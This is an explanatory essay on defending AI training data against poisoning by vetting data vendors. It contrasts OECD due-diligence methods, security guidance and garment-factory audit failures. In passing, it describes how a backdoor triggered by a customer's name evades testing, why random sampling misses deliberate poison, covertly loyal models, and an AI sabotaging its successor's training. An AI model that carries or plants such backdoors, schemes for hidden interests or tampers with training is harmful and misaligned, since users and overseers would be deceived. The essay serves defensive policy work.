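# Vendor due diligence as a defense against poisoned or backdoored training data

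## Poisoned training data and how buyers vet suppliers

Vendor due diligence is the set of checks a buyer makes on a supplier before signing a contract and while the contract runs. Developers of artificial intelligence depend on outside sources for training data, including web pages, licensed archives and examples bought from other companies. Someone could tamper with this material before it reaches the developer. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

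Security agencies already recommend supplier checks as a defense against poisoned training data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five US and foreign partner agencies, advises anyone who trains on third-party data to consider requiring a formal certification from the provider. The value of that certification depends on how poisoning works and who would attempt it.

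### How planted examples become a backdoor

A language model starts out as a very large set of more or less random numbers. In pre-training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model guesses the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right token a little more likely next time. After trillions of repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text.

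Developers then turn the pre-trained model into an assistant through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a typical sequence. People first write ideal answers to sample requests, and the model trains on those. Other people then compare answers and mark which they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Finally, the first model trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than the pre-training data and of higher quality.

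The basic training procedure does not check whether an example is malicious. Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant to several customers, including an invented payroll company called Larkfield. An attacker adds examples to the training data that pair requests about Larkfield's software with code that runs properly but leaves the payroll database open to intruders. The rest of the coding data, which is far larger, pairs ordinary requests with sound code. Training fits the model to both, which can produce an assistant that writes sound code for everyone except Larkfield. This hidden behavior is called a backdoor, and the input that activates it is called the trigger, which here is the customer's name.

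Before release, the developer tests the assistant on thousands of programming tasks. None of them includes the name Larkfield, so the assistant never produces the unsafe code. Its scores are accurate for the inputs tested and look like those of a clean model. A tester who typed the name might notice a problem, but testers have no reason to type it.

A backdoor is the simplest form of sleeper behavior, harmful behavior that stays dormant in testing and appears when a certain condition is met in later use. The condition could be a date, or signs that the model is being used inside a real company. Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments showed that backdoors can survive standard safety training. In a separate experiment, 250 documents were enough to install one.

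Attackers face a trade-off between how many users a backdoor harms and how easily it can be hidden. In a newsletter post, the AI policy researcher Banerjee imagines Chinese intelligence officers poisoning a coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs whenever it detects American software. He doubts this scenario because the backdoor would be triggered so often that, he thinks, someone would quite plausibly have caught it in testing before release. A backdoor triggered by one obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it harms only users whose files contain that phrase. Larkfield's backdoor is this narrow kind, which would do great damage to Larkfield but little to the economy, and which pre-release testing is least likely to find.

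There is little public evidence of real attacks. The most commonly discussed case involves a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator and publishes jailbreaks, prompts that remove a model's safety limits. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, state that he backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories, citing an account that Pliny co-wrote. Banerjee's earlier newsletter post gives a different account, in which Grok 4 had trained on so many of Pliny's posts on X that a prompt with his name was enough to remove its safety limits. Banerjee called this inadvertent and knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories. The claim of a deliberate attack therefore rests largely on Pliny's own word. The Grok 4 episode involved no attack, but it suggests that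 ordinary public text can create a working trigger in a commercial model.

### Where the data comes from

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders a partial view of the sources by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It lists public collections such as Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), Anthropic's own web crawler, licensed works, private datasets from other third parties, chats from users who allowed it, text and images generated by other models, and physical texts that the company acquired. The table below groups the main sources by who could plant something in them.

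| Source | How it reaches the developer | Who could tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and public datasets | The developer crawls sites or downloads a ready-made collection | An outside attacker who edits or takes over a page; the person who compiled the collection |
| Licensed archives | A publisher or other rights holder delivers files under contract | An employee of the publisher; an intruder in its systems |
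| Examples and ratings written by people | A vendor hires workers and sells what they produce | A dishonest worker; the vendor itself; an intruder at the vendor |
| Chats and feedback | Users of the product supply them | Users who set out to skew the feedback |
| Text generated by other models | The developer or a vendor runs a model and keeps its output | Anyone who has already compromised that model |
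| Everything above, once stored | It sits on the developer's own servers | An insider at the developer; an intruder there |

Outsiders can most easily poison training data through the web. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and when a site's owner lets its domain registration lapse, anyone can buy the domain and change the content at the listed addresses. The NSA guidance puts the cost of effective poisoning at about $1,000 for many such datasets and as little as $60 for one of them. But as Banerjee and Aarne point out, the attacker cannot know whether the material will get past the developer's filters or end up in the training run at all.

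Fine-tuning data is harder for attackers to reach than open-web data, but more rewarding to poison. Banerjee and Aarne write that attackers need insider access because most of this data comes from private sources, and that developers probably vet it less strictly than data from the open web. But many people count as insiders here. NIST notes that developers may deliberately collect example answers and preference ratings from a large number of participants. A data vendor's newly hired freelancer, for example, can write directly into the small dataset that shapes the assistant's behavior without having met anyone at the developer or being able to see its filters.

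The European summaries do little to help buyers check those vendors. Anthropic describes its private third-party datasets in one sentence, as covering "diverse domains and content types", and names none of them; the official template asks for names only where they are already public. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) say the law is meant to provide transparency so that people can exercise their rights, above all in copyright and data protection. The law was not designed to protect against tampering. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission will not audit the content itself, though it can act on complaints. In AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), researchers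 reported in August that they had found 39 summaries and believed 20 models still lacked one.

### Who would want to do it

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks by purpose. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work, and performance tests tend to expose it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker's goals. Its mildest form is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. Backdoors are harder to detect. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, in which the model schemes for the attacker across many situations without a trigger.

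Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence to have secret loyalties, though later ones may have both. But the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that tests looking only at a model's answers miss them. The two views differ partly because the position paper counts any model that covertly advances someone's interests, while Banerjee and Aarne count only models that plan on their own.

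Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states the most likely attackers, because states have the money, the skill and a record of sabotaging weapons programs and industrial equipment. They rate the developer's own employees "moderately likely" to attack. This group includes recruits of a foreign intelligence service, people with a grievance, and executives, who can often override security controls. They also consider terrorist groups moderately likely to try, but expect limited skills to confine them to crude poisoning of public datasets. Finally, an AI system with its own goals could interfere with the training of its successor, which they treat as a near-future risk.

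They leave out criminals who are after money, because they think poisoning a model takes considerable skill and pays badly compared with ransomware or stealing the model outright. They see one possible exception, if investment firms rely on language models for advice. An attacker could then buy shares and bias a model to recommend them. They discount this because the attacker could not predict how much the advice would affect actual trades, and because regulators watch for unusual trading.

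The argument is reasonable for attacks on a whole model but weaker for narrow attacks. A thief who wants Larkfield's payroll database has a clear financial motive to plant a backdoor that works only on Larkfield. Banerjee and Aarne could answer that breaking into Larkfield directly would be cheaper, and today it probably would be. But this is a judgment about relative costs that no record of incidents supports, and those costs can change.

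If the paper is right about who the attackers are, contracts with suppliers will not deter them directly. A damages clause works on people who fear losing money, and it will not put off a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a grudge. The data vendor is not on the paper's list of attackers, but states could attack through it, since the paper names supply chain compromise among the means open to them. A contract can give the vendor a financial reason to guard against such an attack. Vetting vendors cannot stop an executive from tampering with his own company's model.

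### Warranties, audits and provenance

Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, urges AI companies to "Know Your Supplier", adapting the phrase from banks' checks on their customers. He draws on tools that buyers of physical goods also use. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has combined such tools into a standard method for vetting suppliers of minerals and clothing.

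A warranty is a contractual promise that a fact is true, with a remedy if it is not. The company that sells coding examples to the assistant's developer might promise that nobody has tampered with them and agree to pay if somebody has, which is meant to show that it will accept financial responsibility for its claim. The warranty's value depends heavily on its wording. The certification that the NSA recommends would attest that a provider's systems are free from *known* compromised data, and a vendor that has never looked for any can sign that in good faith.

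In an audit, an inspector, preferably an independent one, checks whether the supplier's practice matches its paperwork. For a data vendor, that could mean checking who can alter a finished dataset, how the company screens its workers, and whether it filters for poisoned examples as it claims. Sherman suggests independent audits of the firms that clean and format training data. He also suggests that new vendors attest to the steps they take against poisoning.

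Provenance is the record of where data came from and who handled or changed it. The NSA guidance describes a strict version, in which the maker of a dataset cryptographically signs the original, anyone who revises it signs the revision, and a ledger that nobody can rewrite keeps the history. A hash, a short code computed from a file, changes if any part of the file changes, so the buyer can use it to confirm that what arrived is what the vendor sent. Sherman makes clear that such controls catch changes made after collection but not data that was already bad when first uploaded.

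Banerjee suggests another use for a trustworthy record. A developer who is certain of having the exact training data could run all of it back through the finished model and watch for misbehavior. Larkfield's name in the planted examples would then trigger the unsafe code. He concedes that this would be expensive, that the developer might need to know what kind of misbehavior to look for, and that tamper-proof guarantees are hard to obtain.

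### Honest, secure or clean

Sherman separates suppliers who poison data on purpose from suppliers whose weak security lets someone else do it. A buyer also has to ask about the data itself, because checking only the supplier can miss poisoned examples. The same Larkfield examples could reach a buyer in different ways. The vendor's owner may have planted them for a foreign client, which would make the supplier dishonest. The owner may instead be honest, but an intruder used a stolen password to add them the night before delivery, which would make the supplier insecure. Or an honest, well-defended vendor may have copied them in good faith from a public code repository where an attacker had left them. A careful buyer would approve that vendor and still receive a poisoned dataset.

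Ownership checks and warranties mostly address a supplier's honesty, while audits mostly address its security. An honest, secure supplier is more likely to provide clean data, but someone still has to examine the examples, or the model trained on them, to determine whether a particular dataset is clean. NIST warns that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny for data from outside companies and name Scale AI, a large data vendor, as an example. They also list how a vendor could credibly assure a buyer of its data's integrity as a topic for further research.

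### Negligence and concealment

Most supplier vetting checks for negligence. A careless supplier might skip fire drills or let staff share a password, and because it isn't trying to hide these lapses, an inspector with a checklist will find many of them. Bank-style identity checks do look for deception, such as a front company or a hidden owner, but they only establish who the supplier is and can't reveal what is in its files.

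Attackers study the checks that buyers use, and the most ordinary one, reading a random sample, is much better at catching careless work than deliberate poisoning. Suppose a vendor delivers 100,000 coding examples and the buyer's engineers read 300 of them. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad example is above 99 percent if careless workers botched 2 percent of the set, but only about 14 percent if an attacker planted 50 examples and the rest are fine. The engineers would also have to recognize the planted example, which its author wrote to look like competent code.

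Automatic checks have the same problem. The NSA guidance recommends software that removes statistically unusual data points, which works best on poison that looks unusual. For models already in use, it also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a slow decline in performance probably means the world no longer matches the training data, while an abrupt, dramatic change more likely means an attack. Larkfield's assistant would show neither change in its average performance, because the unsafe code goes to one customer and, as far as that customer can tell, it works.

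## From minerals and clothing to AI data: the OECD due diligence method

The OECD's due diligence method gives companies a continuing six-step process for finding and reducing the harm their business does to people and the environment, including through suppliers. Clothing companies, for example, rarely own the factories that sew their shirts, and electronics companies may never meet the miners who dig their metal. Companies follow the method voluntarily, although governments have committed to promoting it. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) applies the same six steps to companies that supply, build or use AI.

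### The six steps

In the first step, a clothing company that buys shirts from 40 factories would adopt a policy on working conditions, make a senior manager responsible for it and tell the factories what it expects. New factories may have to pass a check before they get an order. The OECD also asks buyers to consider whether their own purchasing makes the policy hard to follow. For example, a company that orders 10,000 shirts at two weeks' notice is partly responsible if workers have to do overtime to fill the order.

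The second step is to find the harms. The company cannot investigate 40 factories at once, so it starts where the risk looks greatest, perhaps with crowded older buildings in a country that has few labor inspectors. The OECD ranks harms by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can put it right, so a locked fire exit outranks a late payslip. The company also works out whether it caused each harm, contributed to it, as with the rushed order, or is "directly linked" to it only because it buys from the factory responsible.

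In the third step, the company stops or reduces the harm. If it is partly at fault, it has to change its own practices. If it is only linked to the harm, it uses whatever influence it has over the factory, such as contract terms, a repair plan with deadlines, the prospect of future orders or a warning that it may leave. The OECD treats leaving as a last resort. A buyer may leave when repeated attempts have failed, when no fix is feasible or when the harm is severe enough, but staying is often better if the factory has a realistic prospect of improving. The OECD asks a departing buyer to weigh the social and economic damage. The seamstresses could lose their jobs, and the factory could keep its exits locked while it supplies other customers.

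Ore passes through many hands, and no phone maker can visit every mine. Mineral buyers therefore concentrate on control points, which the OECD defines as "key points of visibility, leverage or transformation" in a product's trade. Smelters are the standard example. A few smelters process ore from many mines, and once they have melted it together, it is hard to tell where the metal came from. So the phone maker checks whether the smelter vets its own suppliers. This saves a lot of work, but the buyer then relies on the smelter's records, and smugglers have sold ore with valid tags.

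In the remaining steps, the company first returns to the factory, or sends an auditor, to check that the exits are now open. Auditors can get this badly wrong, as at a Pakistani factory that was certified three weeks before a fatal fire. The company then publishes what it found and did. Finally, it helps repair any harm it caused or contributed to, for example by paying compensation or medical costs. If it was only linked to the harm, the OECD expects it to press the factory to repair it.

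### Data vendors in the AI guidance

The OECD released the AI guidance on February 19, 2026, with the backing of all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU. The guidance sorts companies into three groups by what they do. Group 1 supplies inputs, including money, chips, computing power and code, and explicitly includes companies that provide data, annotate data or create datasets. Group 2 designs, builds, tests and runs AI systems, and Group 3 uses them. In the running example, the firm that sells coding examples belongs to Group 1, the developer of the coding assistant to Group 2 and the payroll company Larkfield to Group 3. All three groups should carry out due diligence, though most of the OECD's practical examples are for Group 2. The AI guidance excludes mining and the manufacture of hardware components because separate OECD guidance covers them.

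In one OECD scenario, Company Y is developing a system to detect a form of skin cancer and buys labeled images from Company B, whose workers look at thousands of pictures, some of them graphic. Many workers report damage to their mental health, and Company B offers them no support. The OECD classes Company Y as directly linked to this harm. If Company Y keeps buying and does nothing about the harm, it may in time be contributing to it.

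Now suppose someone at Company B had altered the labels so that the detector missed certain tumors. Company Y's own product would have harmed patients, so Company Y could hardly describe itself as merely linked to the harm. It would be a victim of the tampering but also, on a natural reading of the OECD's categories, a contributor to the harm, which would oblige it to help remedy the harm to patients. The OECD does not work through a case of this kind.

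The OECD gives data poisoning one sentence, in a box on data quality, and assigns it to data protection impact assessments. Privacy law in some places requires these reviews before an organization handles personal data in risky ways. They are a poor fit for much of the problem. A purchased set of coding examples may contain no personal data, so a privacy team would have no reason to open a review. The team would also usually focus on the people described in the data rather than on Larkfield.

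Other parts of the guidance would help against poisoning, though they don't mention it. The OECD suggests checking datasets for incorrect labels, keeping records of where data came from and how it was processed, and running a "robust insider threat detection programme". A developer that did all this would be harder to attack, but it would have to work out for itself which checks matter most against someone trying to get past them.

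The box on control points also leaves out data vendors. Its examples are semiconductor manufacturers, foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) and very large online platforms. The OECD looks for points in the supply chain where a few companies deal with many others, and where regulation or audits already apply to those companies or soon will. Large data vendors plausibly meet the first criterion, since one vendor can sell to several competing developers. It is doubtful that they meet the second, because the EU's disclosure rules apply to the model's provider, which can leave its private data suppliers unnamed.

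The training run may be the nearest equivalent to a smelter, since it is where the developer blends material from every source into one model. Larkfield cannot inspect the vendors behind its coding assistant, but it can ask the developer how it vets them. The OECD claims only that this kind of check gives "some comfort".

### A standard of improvement

The OECD calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". Companies do not have to solve every problem immediately, and the OECD expects less of a small firm than of a large one. This approach makes sense for working conditions. If the clothing company gets the fire exits unlocked in 36 of its 40 factories, the people in those 36 are safer that day, and the company can turn to the other four next year.

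The same progress gives less protection against poisoning. Suppose a developer buys data from 40 vendors and brings 36 of them up to a good standard of security. If an attacker can reach only one vendor, picked at random, the developer has cut its risk by up to 90 percent. But an attacker who can choose will look for one of the other four, and one may be enough, since 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor in the experiment mentioned earlier.

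Asking less of small suppliers creates a similar gap. A workshop with 12 employees can endanger a limited number of people, but a data vendor of the same size can deliver as many planted examples as an attacker needs. Ranking suppliers by risk also creates a weakness, because the vendors at the bottom of the list get the fewest checks. Unlike a fire hazard in a factory, an attacker who knows the ranking can move to the vendors that get less scrutiny.

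The OECD's method can accommodate some of this. The OECD tells companies to watch for harms that are unlikely but very severe, so a developer could reasonably rank poisoning near the top of its list and apply strict checks to every vendor, however small. Partial progress also helps somewhat, because each vendor that tightens its security makes an attack harder, and attackers with limited skills may give up. But a developer cannot infer from a good improvement record that a given dataset is clean.

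The preference for staying with a supplier also needs adjusting. If an intruder broke into an honest vendor's systems, the developer might well suspend deliveries, help the vendor fix its security and then resume, much as a clothing company would with a negligent factory. The OECD allows for this. If the vendor's owner planted the examples, a repair plan with deadlines makes no sense, and the severity of the harm would justify ending the relationship at once.

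Neither choice fixes data already delivered. Every model trained on the poisoned delivery still has the backdoor after the vendor changes its passwords, so the developer must find those models and repair or retrain them. In a factory, by contrast, unlocking the exits ends the danger to the people inside.

### Know Your Supplier

Sherman approaches the problem from computer security. His 2025 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares the risks to AI data with the protections organizations already use for any data. Most of the risks are familiar. For example, thieves can steal a training set from a server or intercept it on the way to a customer, and standard measures such as encryption and access controls address both.

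Sherman finds at least two risks that existing practice does not handle well: poisoned training data and backdoors in the trained model. Neither encryption nor access controls can detect examples that were malicious from the start, so he looks to filters that screen the data and tests of how the finished model behaves. He warns that research on backdoor defenses often makes very specific assumptions about how the attacker works, and he says general defenses need more study.

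"Know Your Supplier" is meant to cover both ordinary security risks and these newer ones. The buyer first finds out who owns the supplier, where it is incorporated, and whether it might be a criminal front or open to pressure from a foreign government. Sherman says this could turn up, for example, a dataset from a university linked to the Chinese military, or freelance data labelers with a history of illicit hacking. The buyer then looks at the supplier's security, using contract requirements, training and independent audits. The buyer might also ask for an AI bill of materials, a list of the components that went into a system.

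The same questions apply to free data. If a university hosts a public image collection, Sherman would have a developer ask whether the university made the images or is storing them for someone else, and whether outsiders can upload whatever they like, since a developer can't tell either from a familiar name on the website.

For poisoning, he suggests that buyers record which of their suppliers have security plans that omit it. Government agencies could go further and require any company offering them a model to explain how it tested for backdoors. These requests take little effort and would expose suppliers that have not considered the problem. They are less informative about a supplier that does filter its data, because the buyer then needs to know how well the filter works, and the supplier may not know.

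Sherman acknowledges that AI data can be hard to vet because much of it comes from companies that disclose little, or from free websites where it is unclear who has handled a dataset. He compares this to buying commercial software, whose makers may also refuse to show their code or list their contractors. He argues that audits and continuous monitoring can still reduce the risk.

In guidance on AI supply chains, cyber agencies from several allied countries also recommended questioning suppliers. The guidance first appeared in October 2025, and the NSA released it in March 2026. Such questions work best on honest vendors. A buyer learns something useful when a vendor admits it does not screen for poisoned examples. But a vendor that says it does screen may have a good filter, a poor one or a reason to lie, and the buyer cannot tell which from the answer. Contract terms can make a false answer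 costly, at least for a vendor with money to lose.

### Harm to workers and harm to the buyer

The OECD built its method around harm to people outside the company, and the AI guidance keeps that focus. When the OECD announced the guidance, it gave as examples of risk low pay and distress among data labelers, the energy and water that data centers use, leaks of private information, and deepfakes. The examples did not include tampering with training data. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, had already argued that AI companies should borrow from the garment and mineral trades, but its argument was about the rights of data workers.

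Critics of the guidance mostly want more attention to such harms. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that spent two years lobbying over the text, calls the guidance a useful resource but faults it for not listing, with examples, AI's many risks to human rights, workers and the environment. It also wanted the guidance to warn about repressive governments using AI and to state plainly where other AI standards fall short on consulting and compensating affected people.

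To keep the guidance from going out of date, the OECD took what it calls a "risk-agnostic" approach, which leaves each company to identify its own priorities. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) objected to this in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. The approach lets a developer put poisoning first, but does very little to prompt a developer that has never considered it.

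A shirt from a dangerous factory is as good as any other shirt, and metal from an abusive mine works well in a phone. The company that buys them loses nothing directly, so it may do little to protect workers until journalists, unions or regulators apply pressure. But a developer that buys poisoned data ends up with a compromised model, so it has its own reason to pay for thorough checks and to distrust a cheap certificate.

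This self-interest should help, but it is weakest for narrow backdoors. Larkfield would lose its payroll data, but if nobody traced the theft back to the training data, the developer would suffer no loss and would not learn that its data was poisoned. A developer that does discover poison may prefer to keep quiet to protect its reputation, leaving the vendor's other customers exposed. The OECD asks companies to publish the significant risks they find but makes allowance for commercial confidentiality and security concerns. It also suggests confidential systems for sharing information about suppliers, which could warn other buyers without a public announcement.

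Even a company that wants to find poisoned data may not be able to. The OECD's method relies heavily on asking the people affected, such as seamstresses who know that the fire exit is locked. Larkfield's staff, by contrast, have no idea that their company's name is in a training set. The vendor's own workers are best placed to notice, because they might see a colleague editing finished examples or receive an odd instruction about one customer's software. They would need a safe way to report it, and the OECD already recommends whistleblower procedures for a company's staff.

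## Ali Enterprises: a factory certified three weeks before a fatal fire

Ali Enterprises was a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, that made clothes mainly for the German discount chain KiK. On August 20, 2012, the Italian inspection company RINA certified that the factory met SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions, including health and safety. On September 11, a fire killed more than 250 people there, many of them trapped behind locked exits. The case became a standard example of a failed social audit, which is an inspection of a workplace against a labor or safety standard, usually by a private firm.

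### The certificate and the fire

Several organizations stood between KiK and the factory. The nonprofit Social Accountability International (SAI) runs the SA8000 standard. A related body, SAAS, decides which companies may issue certificates, and it had approved RINA. RINA used a Karachi subcontractor, RI&CA, for the audit, as described in *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a case report by ECCHR, a European legal group that has supported the victims' families. According to SAI's *Q & A* on the fire, SAAS learned the date of the certificate from RINA and immediately began an investigation.

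In 2018, a coalition of labor, consumer and human rights groups filed a complaint against RINA. According to the clothing trade publication Just Style (2018), the coalition said the auditors had described several safe escape routes and enough firefighting equipment. The coalition said that workers instead faced locked doors and blocked routes, and that the one extinguisher they could have used was broken. It said the auditors had also missed an illegally built floor, a fire alarm that didn't work, child labor and excessive overtime.

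RINA (2018) replied that the factory had complied with SA8000 during its two-stage audit, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards appeared to show substantially different conditions. Such a change could explain the locked doors, since a manager can unlock a door for an inspector and lock it again afterwards. It does not explain the extra floor well, because the floor would have had to be built in those two months. The coalition also alleged that nobody from RINA or RI&CA had visited the factory, which RINA's account contradicts. RINA has withheld the audit report, citing legal reasons, so outsiders cannot use it to settle the dispute.

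Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, examined how much the building itself contributed to the deaths. *The Ali Enterprises Factory Fire* describes how the group built a 3D model from photographs, witness sketches and survivors' testimony. With outside specialists, the group simulated how the smoke spread and how people tried to leave, then repeated the evacuation in versions of the building that complied with the law. According to ECCHR's *The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany*, the simulations showed that a few more exits, accessible stairs and marked escape routes would have saved many lives. ECCHR commissioned the work for a lawsuit against KiK, so it is evidence from one side, but survivors and unions describe the same blocked exits.

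### The arson case

Pakistani prosecutors accused two members of the Muttahida Qaumi Movement (MQM), a political party with a strong presence in Karachi, of burning the factory because its owners refused to pay protection money. An antiterrorism court sentenced both men to death in September 2020 and gave four factory employees life in prison. Dawn (2023) reported that the Sindh High Court later cleared the four employees but upheld the death sentences, relying partly on a forensic report that ruled out a short circuit.

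On June 10, 2026, Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted both men, giving them the benefit of the doubt. The case involved about 400 witnesses. According to Dawn's *After SC verdict, families of Baldia factory fire victims seek answers* (2026), only one claimed to have seen one of the accused with a bag of chemicals, and none saw anyone light the fire. The provincial government asked the court to reconsider, but it refused on October 7, as Abbasi (2026) reported in *SC dismisses Sindh govt’s review pleas in Baldia factory fire case*. The cause of the fire remains in dispute.

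An auditor could hardly have identified an arsonist in advance, but could have found locked exits, which trap people in any fire. After the 2020 verdict, the union leader Nasir Mansoor similarly argued in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* that the main issue was the lack of a proper firefighting system, whether or not the fire was deliberate. He also lists barred windows, broken equipment, a lack of fire drills and a building design that the authorities had never approved.

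By the same reasoning, an audit of a data vendor can be useful even though the auditor probably won't recognize an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service. If every employee can change a finished dataset without a second person's approval, the auditor can find that weakness and have the vendor fix it before anyone exploits it.

### Compensation without a ruling on responsibility

KiK paid $1 million in relief shortly after the fire. After four more years of campaigning and negotiation, the company agreed in September 2016 to put $5.15 million into a pension fund for survivors and bereaved families. Payments began in May 2018, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Families affected by 2012 Ali Enterprises fire finally receive life-long pensions*. By June 2026, the pensions ranged from about 9,000 to 35,000 rupees a month.

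Meanwhile, one survivor and three relatives of dead workers had sued KiK in Dortmund, Germany, for €30,000 each. Clifford Chance's *The failure of the Kik Case* (2019) sets out the claimants' argument that KiK owed the workers a duty of care and was also liable for the factory's negligence. The court dismissed the case in January 2019 because the time limit for claims had expired, and a higher court then refused the claimants legal aid. The case ended without a ruling on whether KiK was responsible for safety in a factory it did not own.

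The 2018 complaint against RINA went to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The office can mediate but cannot order a company to pay. After two meetings in 2019, it proposed that RINA pay $400,000 to those affected, send a representative to express sympathy to the families and work to improve its audits. The complainants signed in March 2020. RINA refused and, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, indicated that the payment was the main obstacle.

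The office closed the case that December by recommending a "humanitarian gesture" that would not imply liability. OECD Watch reports that by August 2022 RINA had made no such gesture to the families, though it had donated money to a school in Lahore. It had not apologized either, because it did not believe it had caused the accident or materially contributed to it. RINA reported new procedures for managing risk and vetting other companies.

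### How an unsafe factory can pass an audit

Without the audit report, it is hard to tell which weaknesses mattered most at Ali Enterprises, but investigators and campaigners have found several that recur across the industry.

The factory often chooses and pays its own auditor. An owner who wants a certificate without the cost of a new staircase therefore has a reason to look for a lenient firm, and a strict firm risks losing his business. Brands can make this worse by demanding certificates while pushing down prices. *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Clean Clothes Campaign, cites research by Mark Anner showing that the prices brands paid suppliers in Bangladesh fell 13 percent between 2013 and 2018. A data vendor could face similar pressure if its customers wanted both stronger security and cheaper training examples.

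Many factories also know when the auditor is coming, which gives managers time to unlock doors, clear the aisles and send underage workers home. After the fire, SAI arranged unannounced fire inspections at its certified factories in Pakistan and temporarily halted new certifications.

Workers could tell an auditor what happens on an ordinary day, but managers can coach them beforehand. A seamstress who regularly works until ten might say she leaves at six, especially if her supervisor is nearby. She could speak more freely away from the factory, but ECCHR says many private audits include no off-site interviews.

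Subcontracting makes it harder for a buyer to know who did the checking. RINA's name was on the Ali Enterprises certificate, but the buyer relied largely on the work of RI&CA, a firm it may never have heard of. Accreditation is supposed to deal with this problem by having SAAS oversee the companies that issue certificates, but SAAS could not tell from RINA's procedures alone whether RI&CA had checked the fire exits in Karachi.

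Even a careful audit shows only a factory's condition at the time of the visit, and RINA said its certification relied on periodic audits and checks of samples. If the factory had complied in July and locked its doors in August, the certificate would still have looked valid in September. This problem would be just as serious at a data vendor, which might pass an audit in March and hire a dishonest freelancer in April.

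Finally, secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. The Clean Clothes Campaign says nearly all audit reports stay confidential. If the workers at Ali Enterprises had been able to read a report describing several clear escape routes, they could have said it was wrong. The final statement by the Italian National Contact Point (2020) records that RINA also refused to allow publication of the conciliator's report.

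Some secrecy protects people. When the Swedish organization Swedwatch and a Pakistani partner reported abuses in textile factories, they did not give SAI the factories' names. SAI (2025) called that decision understandable, but without the names it could not tell whether any of the factories held its certificate.

### What the Rana Plaza audits left out

A certificate can also cover less than a buyer assumes. In a February notice, SAAS (2026) stressed that SA8000 is "not a legal compliance audit" and that a criminal investigation does not automatically suspend a company's certificate.

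The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed in April 2013, killing 1,134 people. The German company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories under a scheme run by the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an industry group. Kelly and colleagues write that auditors had declared the building safe, and ECCHR filed a complaint calling the company's audit deficient. TÜV Rheinland responded that a social audit examines working conditions and does not test a building's structure.

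If that description of the audit is correct, even a diligent auditor could have checked the pay records and fire extinguishers without learning whether the columns could carry the weight above them. The buyer would have needed a structural engineer to check that. Similarly, a data vendor's security certificate may cover the vendor's passwords and servers but not the training examples the vendor sells.

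### Who pays the auditor

The Clean Clothes Campaign has documented more than 200 failed audits. These cases show what can go wrong, but because the collection includes only failures, it cannot show how often audits fail or which reforms would help.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Teams with less training or experience also reported fewer, as did all-male teams and auditors who had visited the same factory before.

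The researchers had no independent count of the violations in each factory, so these are differences in what auditors reported. A factory that pays for its own audit might simply be better run. The study accounts for many differences between factories but cannot rule out every such explanation.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence because its researchers had independent measurements. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors, while the researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other group and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. In the second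 year, these assigned auditors could also earn more for accurate reports. Engineers later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, fine particles in the smoke. The independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain as ordinary error. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

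The experiment shows that better incentives can make auditors more honest without replacing the whole profession. It provides less evidence about which change caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Its success also depended on a regulator that could act on the reports, since plant owners would have had little reason to buy cleaner equipment if an accurate report had no consequences.

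### The Bangladesh Accord

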